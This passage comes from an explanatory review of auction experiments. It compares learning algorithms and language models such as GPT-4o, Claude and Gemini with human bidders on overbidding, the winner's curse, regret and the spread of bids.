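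These errors do not cancel out, because the bidders adjust faster when the range of values is narrow. Suppose the range alternates quickly between 0–50 and 50–150. The lowest possible value averages 25, but the bidders' estimate settles near 17 because they learn faster when the range is 0–50. With two bidders, the average price is then about 4 below the equilibrium price. If the narrow range were the higher one, the estimate would be too high and the seller would gain. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for uniform values and find the same pattern in simulations with other distributions. They have no human data, but their result is a reason not to treat overbidding or underbidding as a fixed trait of a learning rule.

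Researchers can also train neural networks to find equilibrium bids for bidders with a chosen utility function. They can use this method for auctions that are too complicated to solve by hand, but they cannot use it to determine which utility function people have. Since risk aversion and loser's regret share a bid formula in ordinary first-price auctions, a network trained with either could match people's bids equally well.

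### Regret as a measure of performance

In machine learning, "regret" is the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight. This technical meaning is easy to confuse with the feeling.

For example, suppose a program with a value of 60 bids 30 in three auctions, and the rival bids 20, 50 and 35. The program wins only the first auction and earns 30. If it had bid 36 every time, it would have won the first and third auctions and earned 24 in each, or 48 in total. No other whole-number bid would have done better, so the program's regret is 18.

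In regret theory, a person who made the same bids would have a total regret of 45. They paid 10 more than they needed to win the first auction, and missed profits of 10 in the second and 25 in the third. This total is larger than the machine-learning figure because regret theory compares each bid with the best one for that auction, while the machine-learning measure compares all of them with one fixed bid.

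The two ideas can even conflict. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero, so it eventually earns at least as much as the best fixed choice. Against two rivals who bid at the benchmark, a program with a value of 60 would therefore have to earn about as much as a bid of 40 does. A person with strong loser's regret might bid 48 instead and earn 0.98 less per auction on average. That shortfall is regret by the machine-learning measure, even though the person bid higher to avoid regret.

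### What a match can establish

If a program without emotions bids as people do, then emotions aren't needed to produce those bids, but people may still have them and may not follow the program's rule. Average bids are especially weak evidence for any one explanation, because unequal impulses are only one of several that fit the same bid/value ratio.

The order of the bids is more informative. A bidder whose value, rivals and attitude to risk or regret never change should keep making the same bid. The students in Bari changed their bids, and the direction depended on what had just happened, which is good evidence that they were reacting to results. But Katuščák and colleagues point out that impulse balance may describe people who learn from experience how much they dislike a miss and then start to anticipate the feeling. Bids that rise after losses and fall after wins fit that explanation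 too.

In Katuščák and colleagues' Prague experiments, pairs of students overbid heavily in a single paid auction, although they had no earlier wins or losses to react to. Learning from misses may explain why feedback changes bids over a long series of auctions, but it can't explain why these students bid so high from the start.

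## Do language models bid like people?

A language model can read the instructions an experimenter would give a student and reply with a bid. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of their experiments with one model at under $400, against roughly $15,000 for a comparable study with people. If models bid as people do, a seller could try out new auction rules on them first. Language models differ from the learning programs described above because nobody gives them a bidding rule and they have probably read about auctions, including many of the experiments.

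Bidding "like people" can mean several things. Suppose people with a value of 60 bid 64 on average in a second-price auction.

- A model that bids 56 makes an error of the same size, but in the opposite direction.
- A model that bids 70 errs in the same direction, but by more.
- A model can get the size and direction wrong and still rank auctions by difficulty as people do, making its largest errors where people make theirs.
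- It can respond as people do when the experimenter changes something, such as the feedback.
- It can match people's average bid but not their variety. Twenty students might bid anything from 50 to 80, while 20 copies of a model all bid 64.

To forecast revenue, a seller needs a model that gets the size, direction and spread of bids right, but a model that only ranks two auction designs correctly is enough to tell which one confuses bidders less.

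### Five models in seven auctions

Shah and colleagues changed their conclusions as their evidence grew. Their 2024 workshop paper, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, reported that models show many of the human traits seen in the laboratory. The September 2025 version still found that models' bidding agrees with the experimental literature and resembles that of risk-averse people. The September 2026 version, which adds more models and puts the human data on a common scale, concludes that models "do not replicate human auction behavior".

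In the newest experiments, three copies of the same model bid against each other in a single auction. Each copy read the rules, its value and an instruction to maximize expected profit, then wrote a short plan and a bid. The experiments used five models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini does reason at length, and Llama-3-8B is a small model.

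Private values ranged from 0 to 49. In some auctions they were "affiliated": each value was the sum of a part shared by all bidders and a part specific to each bidder. Bidders still knew their own values, but a high value made it more likely that rivals had high values too.

Shah and colleagues measured errors by the scaled mean absolute deviation (SMAD), the average distance of bids from the benchmark as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. With three bidders, the first-price benchmark averages 16.33 for these values, so bids that miss the benchmark by 4.08 on average have a SMAD of 25 percent. Bids above and below the benchmark count equally.

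They did not have people's individual bids, so they rebuilt them from published averages, regression lines and shares of high and low bids. The table gives the SMADs in percent. A dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
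| First-price, private | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, departures hidden, affiliated | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, departures shown, affiliated | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

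GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at the benchmark whenever it knew its value. It recorded no bids in the clock auctions because it wrote out the best strategy instead of answering at each price.

No model matched the size of people's errors in more than two of the five private-value formats, even allowing for uncertainty in the rebuilt data. The closest match, between Claude and people in first-price auctions, is also the least trustworthy, because the human figure comes from groups of five and Claude's from groups of three. Group size changes the SMAD even when people bid the same way. Someone who bids their full value has a SMAD of 25 percent in a group of five and 50 percent in a group of three.

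The human figure of 24.8 percent would therefore fit people who bid about their full value and gave up all profit, which is how the paper's appendix describes the rebuilt bids. If that description were right, nearly all of the rebuilt bids should be above the benchmark. But a third of those that missed the benchmark are below it, and Kagel and Levin themselves counted 78 percent of all bids above it.

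Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's 2009 experiment offers a fairer comparison, since each student faced two rivals. Students who were paid for one auction per bid offered about 74 percent of their values. Nearly all of Claude's errors were overbids, so its SMAD implies bids of about 82 percent of its values. Claude therefore seems to have overbid more than those students.

The models' errors also vary from test to test. GPT-4o's SMAD in the private-value second-price auction was 8.7 percent in the main experiment and 11.8 percent in another test with the standard rules. It was 14.8 and 12.9 percent when the experimenters changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

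### Too high in one auction, too low in another

The three large models overbid in first-price auctions, as people do. Of their bids that were more than 2 percent away from the benchmark, between 86 and 98 percent were too high.

In second-price auctions, about 92 percent of people's mistaken bids are too high. By contrast, 81 percent of GPT-4o's mistaken bids and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude's were mostly too high. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested the same three models and Google's Gemma 3 27B in second-price auctions, and all four, including Claude, bid too low on average. With values averaging 24.50, the shortfall ranged from 0.50 for Claude to 5.30 for Gemma.

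Risk aversion can't explain the low second-price bids, though the 2025 version suggested it as an explanation for the high first-price ones. Even a risk-averse bidder does best in a second-price auction by bidding their value. A habit of bidding somewhat below value in both kinds of auction would explain both errors, because the same bid is too high in a first-price auction and too low in a second-price one.

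GPT-4o comes close to doing this. Its SMAD implies that it bid at most about 85 percent of its value on average in first-price auctions. It bid 88 percent of its value in the second-price test where its SMAD was 11.8 percent. Gemini and Claude adjusted more, to about 95 and 102 percent. People in Kagel and Levin's experiment, by contrast, responded to the payment rule.

### What a matching ranking is worth

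Shah and colleagues think models can predict only how auctions rank by difficulty. They compared the five private-value formats two at a time and counted how often the same format was harder for both a model and people. GPT-4o matched people on eight of the ten pairs. Claude and Gemini each had enough bids in four formats and matched people on five of six pairs. Llama-3-8B matched people on none of its three pairs. GPT-5-mini's errors were too small to rank.

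The agreement held up when the researchers resampled the models' bids and redrew the human data within its margins of error. That rules out noise in the bids as the cause, but with so few formats, the agreement could still be luck. A model that ranked five formats at random would agree with people on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12 percent of the time. With four formats, it would agree on at least five of the six pairs about 17 percent of the time. Agreement this close from three models is stronger evidence than from one, but the models are similar, so their results are hardly independent.

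Part of the ranking also follows from arithmetic. A program that always bids 85 percent of its value, whatever the payment rule, has a SMAD of 27.5 percent in a first-price auction with three bidders and 15 percent in a second-price auction, so it does worse in the first-price auction, as people do. This ranking holds for any fixed fraction above 80 percent and reverses for any below it. Llama-3-8B seems to have bid a little under half of its value in both auctions, which is consistent with its reversed ranking.

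Agreement on the ranking is more convincing for Claude and Gemini, which did respond to the payment rule, than for GPT-4o, the model with the most data.

### The same improvement for a different reason

Ascending-clock auctions help both models and people. With affiliated values, GPT-4o's SMAD fell from 10.7 percent in sealed-bid auctions to less than 1 percent in clock auctions, a larger improvement than people showed. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's average shortfall dropped from 5.30 to 0.30.

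The cause may be different, however. In Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's experiment, people benefited from seeing rivals leave but not significantly from choosing when to leave. GPT-4o did at least as well when it couldn't see rivals leave, so it apparently benefited from answering one easy question at a time, such as whether to stay or leave at a price of 20 when its value is 26.

Shah and colleagues also kept the bids sealed and changed only the description, telling models that their bid would act as an exit price on a simulated clock. People bid closer to their values in a similar format. The table gives the models' SMADs.

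| Model | Standard description | Clock description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Three of the four models improved. Claude's improvement is doubtful, since the share of its bids within 2 percent of its value dropped from 28 to 7 percent. Gemini's errors nearly doubled. The paper's explanation is that Gemini was already close to the best strategy and had little to gain, but that would explain a lack of improvement, not larger errors.

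Other changes of wording suggest some of what the models lacked. Zhu and colleagues found that setting out the possible outcomes of a bid, the contingent reasoning that people find hard, roughly halved the errors. Prompts to think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall, perhaps because the best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on opponents.

The models wrote short plans before bidding. The prompts that improved the bids did not make these plans show more understanding, and other prompts improved the plans but not the bids. A plan that mentions regret or risk is therefore little evidence that either one determined the bid.

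Models also reproduced a pattern from online auctions. On eBay, which closes auctions at a fixed time, many people wait until the last moment to bid. Amazon's old auctions extended the deadline after a late bid, and bidders waited much less. In simulated auctions with ten bidding periods, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline and 2 of 30 with an extendable one. The instructions named eBay, so the models could have been repeating what they had read about it.

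### A common value that the signal hardly reveals

All five models made larger errors in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people did. Shah and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of the winner's curse, though they conclude from it that the curse is stronger under first-price rules for both models and people.

The item's value V was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 29, and each bidder's signal could be off by up to 20 in either direction, so signals ran from 0 to 49. Because the instructions stated the range of V, no bid above 29 could be right, whatever the signal.

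Most signals contain no information about V. A signal of 35 can occur with any V from 20 to 29 and is equally likely with each. The same is true of every signal from 9 to 40, or about 78 percent of signals. A bidder with one of these signals should ignore it and estimate the value at 24.50, the middle of the range.

Winning still slightly lowers a bidder's estimate of the item's value. If a bidder has a signal of 35 and both rivals have lower ones, the estimate falls from 24.50 to about 24.05. In Kagel and Levin's design, with the same error in the signals and three bidders, it would fall from 35 to 25. The contingent reasoning that matters so much in their auctions changes the estimate by less than half a dollar here. A model that bids 32 has made a different mistake by relying on its signal more than on the stated range.

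The benchmark also has problems. The paper's appendix gives Kagel and Levin's formula for the equilibrium first-price bid, which is valid only for signals at least ε inside both ends of the range of values. Here the signal would have to be both at least 40 and at most 9, so the formula is never valid. For a signal of 45, it gives a bid of about 32 for an item worth no more than 29. For the second-price auction, the appendix appears to use the signal itself as the benchmark, but Kagel and Levin's equilibrium bid with three bidders is lower than the signal.

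The paper is also inconsistent about whether its common-value SMADs measure bids or profits, and its human figure for second-price auctions comes from ascending auctions. GPT-5-mini's SMAD in first-price auctions was 30 percent with common values, compared with 0.08 percent with private values. The model might have been able to solve a textbook auction but not an unfamiliar one. Because the benchmark is doubtful, it might instead have been bidding sensibly in both.

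Profits are easier to interpret, and the paper gives them for GPT-4o in groups of four to seven. The last two columns are a rough calculation that assumes signals were again off by up to 20 and the winner had the highest signal.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winner's average profit, first-price | Average excess of the highest signal over V | Implied first-price discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
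| 4 | 1.30 | −2.54 | 12.00 | 9.46 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −4.40 | 13.33 | 8.93 |
| 6 | −2.82 | −5.46 | 14.29 | 8.83 |
| 7 | −2.83 | −5.55 | 15.00 | 9.45 |

GPT-4o overpaid in the first-price auctions. In groups of seven, no winner made a profit. If V had the same range as before, the average winning bid was about 30, more than the item could be worth.

GPT-4o's losses grew with the number of bidders, as people's do. But people in Kagel and Levin's experiment raised their bids when they faced more rivals, whereas GPT-4o seems to have subtracted about 9 from its signal whatever the group size. Its losses grew because the highest of seven signals is, on average, further above the true value than the highest of four. It also lost money in groups of four, where Kagel and Levin's experienced students made good profits, so it did no better than a first-time bidder.

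The models' smaller losses in second-price auctions don't show much about how they think. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the models would have lost less money even if they had bid the same amounts as in first-price auctions.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 conference paper, also finds a winner's curse when ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions. Both models bid below their signals, but not far enough below when the signals were high. When the signals were low, the models did not allow enough for the chance that the item was worth more. Seeing the results of earlier auctions made the curse less severe. In Shah and colleagues' private-value auctions, by contrast, GPT-4o's errors showed no trend over 15 rounds of feedback.

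The "human" bidders in the conference paper were programs, so the paper compares language models with equilibrium bidding and with simulated people. It also reports that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to models that bid aggressively. In Kagel and Levin's design, the equilibrium bid remains the best reply if all rivals bid below their signals by the same amount, even if that amount is too small. The result may therefore depend on the models bidding most aggressively when their signals are high.

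### When models show an effect more clearly than people do

The feedback experiments allow a closer comparison, because researchers have repeated one of them with people at two universities as part of a replication project. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 models the tasks from nine experiments in that project, including Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's 2008 auction. In that auction, one group learned the winning bid, and the other also learned how much lower the winner could have bid and still won.

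A model passed the test if the second group bid less and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level. The five that passed were the three largest of four Qwen models, the largest of three LLaMA models and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, the two smaller LLaMA models and the smallest Qwen model failed.

People would have failed too, since only one of the four human replications was significant at the 5 percent level and none at the 1 percent level. Zhang and colleagues describe the human results as consistent across sites and in line with the original findings, but that overstates the results of this experiment. GPT-3.5 failed with a p-value of 0.21, almost the same as that of the first human run in Wisconsin.

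The models that passed did so by much larger margins than any human group has. Judging from the p-values, each group had 20 simulated bidders. At that size, the test statistic for Qwen-72B means that the groups' averages were almost 10 standard deviations apart. The difference was about 2.5 standard deviations for LLaMA-70B and averaged about 0.3 in the human replications. Either the feedback changed the models' bids much more than people's, or the simulated bidders in each group were much more alike than human bidders are.

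Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles people, and even weaker evidence of anything like regret. The models had instructions to maximize profit, and one group then received feedback on how much less it could have paid. Given those instructions, bidding less after such feedback makes sense even for a program with no feelings. In the one model that Zhang and colleagues tested at many temperatures, the effect appeared at only some of them.

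A better test would compare the size of the effect in models with its size in people. In the four human replications, the bid/value ratio fell by about 0.02. A model whose ratio fell by the same amount, and whose bidders varied as much as the students did, would match people more closely than a model whose effect had a tiny p-value.

### Twenty copies of one bidder

Simulated bidders tend to be too similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues compared the full range of answers from models and people using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. For LLaMA-70B, differences in the spread of answers accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In the feedback auction, the difference in average bids mattered more.

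In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found little variety among simulated sellers. They had 40 copies of each model set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, in 60 second-price auctions, and gave each copy the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
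| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models' profits were close to people's, but this doesn't show that they behaved alike, because the reserve price has little effect on profit in these auctions unless it is very high. Even with personal profiles, the models set reserve prices that varied only a third to a half as much as people's.

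Variety in bids matters to a seller because the highest bid sets the price. If three bidders in a first-price auction all value an item at 60 and their bids are equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 55, the average bid is 45, but the highest averages 50. A seller who simulated these bidders with three identical copies of a model, each bidding 45, would underestimate the expected price by 5. In a common-value auction, identical copies would also understate the winner's curse, because the winner is often someone who made an unusually large mistake.

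People also change their bids from one round to the next. The students in Bari changed 87 percent of theirs, mostly in the direction the last result suggested. Models are more likely to settle on one number. When Zhang and colleagues prompted LLaMA-70B to reason in stages before each decision, its output sometimes gave uncertainty as a reason to repeat the last choice. The simulated participants that did this most tended to be the least like people.

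Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, and across the nine experiments this often brought them closer to people's. But the added variation is random, whereas people's bids differ partly because some people are more cautious or experienced than others. Raising the temperature also produces more unusable answers. In the feedback auction, no temperature made the medium-sized Qwen model do as well as the largest one.

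### Bidders who have read the textbook

Some of these models can state the solution of a first-price auction, and their training data may also include the finding that people overbid in it. Both kinds of knowledge spoil the comparison with people, because a model that recalls the solution will bid better than people do, and one that recalls the experiments might copy people's bids without sharing whatever causes the overbidding.

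In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that the first problem is general. People make errors because they have to work out a bid with limited time and attention. A model can find the answer in its training data, so it should play well-known games almost perfectly and err only in unfamiliar ones. Teo's evidence on auctions is the earlier version of Shah and colleagues' paper, which claims that models bid like risk-averse people.

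Among the models, only GPT-5-mini made private-value bids that fit this idea. The rule of bidding one's value in a second-price auction must be among the most frequently printed results in auction theory, yet GPT-4o usually bid less, so a model that has read the rule won't necessarily follow it.

Teo proposes rewording the game and checking whether the bids change. In the 2025 version of their paper, Shah and colleagues had already tried other languages and currencies, which made little difference. But such changes leave the solution the same, so a model that has memorized it would still pass. Shifting the range of values is a better check. With three bidders and values between 0 and 49, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value. If values run from 20 to 69, it is the value minus a third of its distance from 20, so a bidder with a value of 60 should bid 46.67, while a model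 that uses the memorized formula will bid 40.

A model can also find the right answer and then not act on it. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small reasoning models on a bidding task that a calculator could solve. Most of their losses came after they had worked out the value of the best option. People who fall for the winner's curse usually go wrong earlier, because they don't consider what winning implies.

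### Teaching a model to make people's mistakes

All the models above were general-purpose, and in most of the tests they were instructed to make as much money as possible. Students in the laboratory have the same goal, so this is a fair way to compare the two as bidders. But it is odd to use these tests to find out what a model knows about people, because a model that is good at auctions could still predict a student's bid if asked.

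Showing models examples of human behavior makes them act somewhat more like people. Feng and colleagues gave their simulated sellers part of a real person's record and asked them to continue it. The models' prices moved closer to people's but remained less varied. With this method, a model may learn to repeat one experiment without learning to predict the next.

Other researchers train models directly on human decisions. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025 as a general model of human choices in psychology experiments. That same year, Jay Corrigan, Carola Grebitus and Matthew Rousu considered whether current language models are useful for studying what people will pay in experimental auctions. The natural test for any such model is an auction it has not seen, with human bids collected after its training ended.

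The models compared with human bidders are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The newest, GPT-5-mini, is from August 2025. Zhu and colleagues chose weaker models on purpose, because models that already bid close to their values leave little for a better design to correct. Stronger models will probably bid even less like people in private-value auctions, where good reasoning leads to the benchmark bid and people bid above it. Common-value auctions are harder to predict. A model that reasons well should avoid the winner's curse, but GPT-5-mini's result in these auctions is too unclear to show whether better reasoning is enough.
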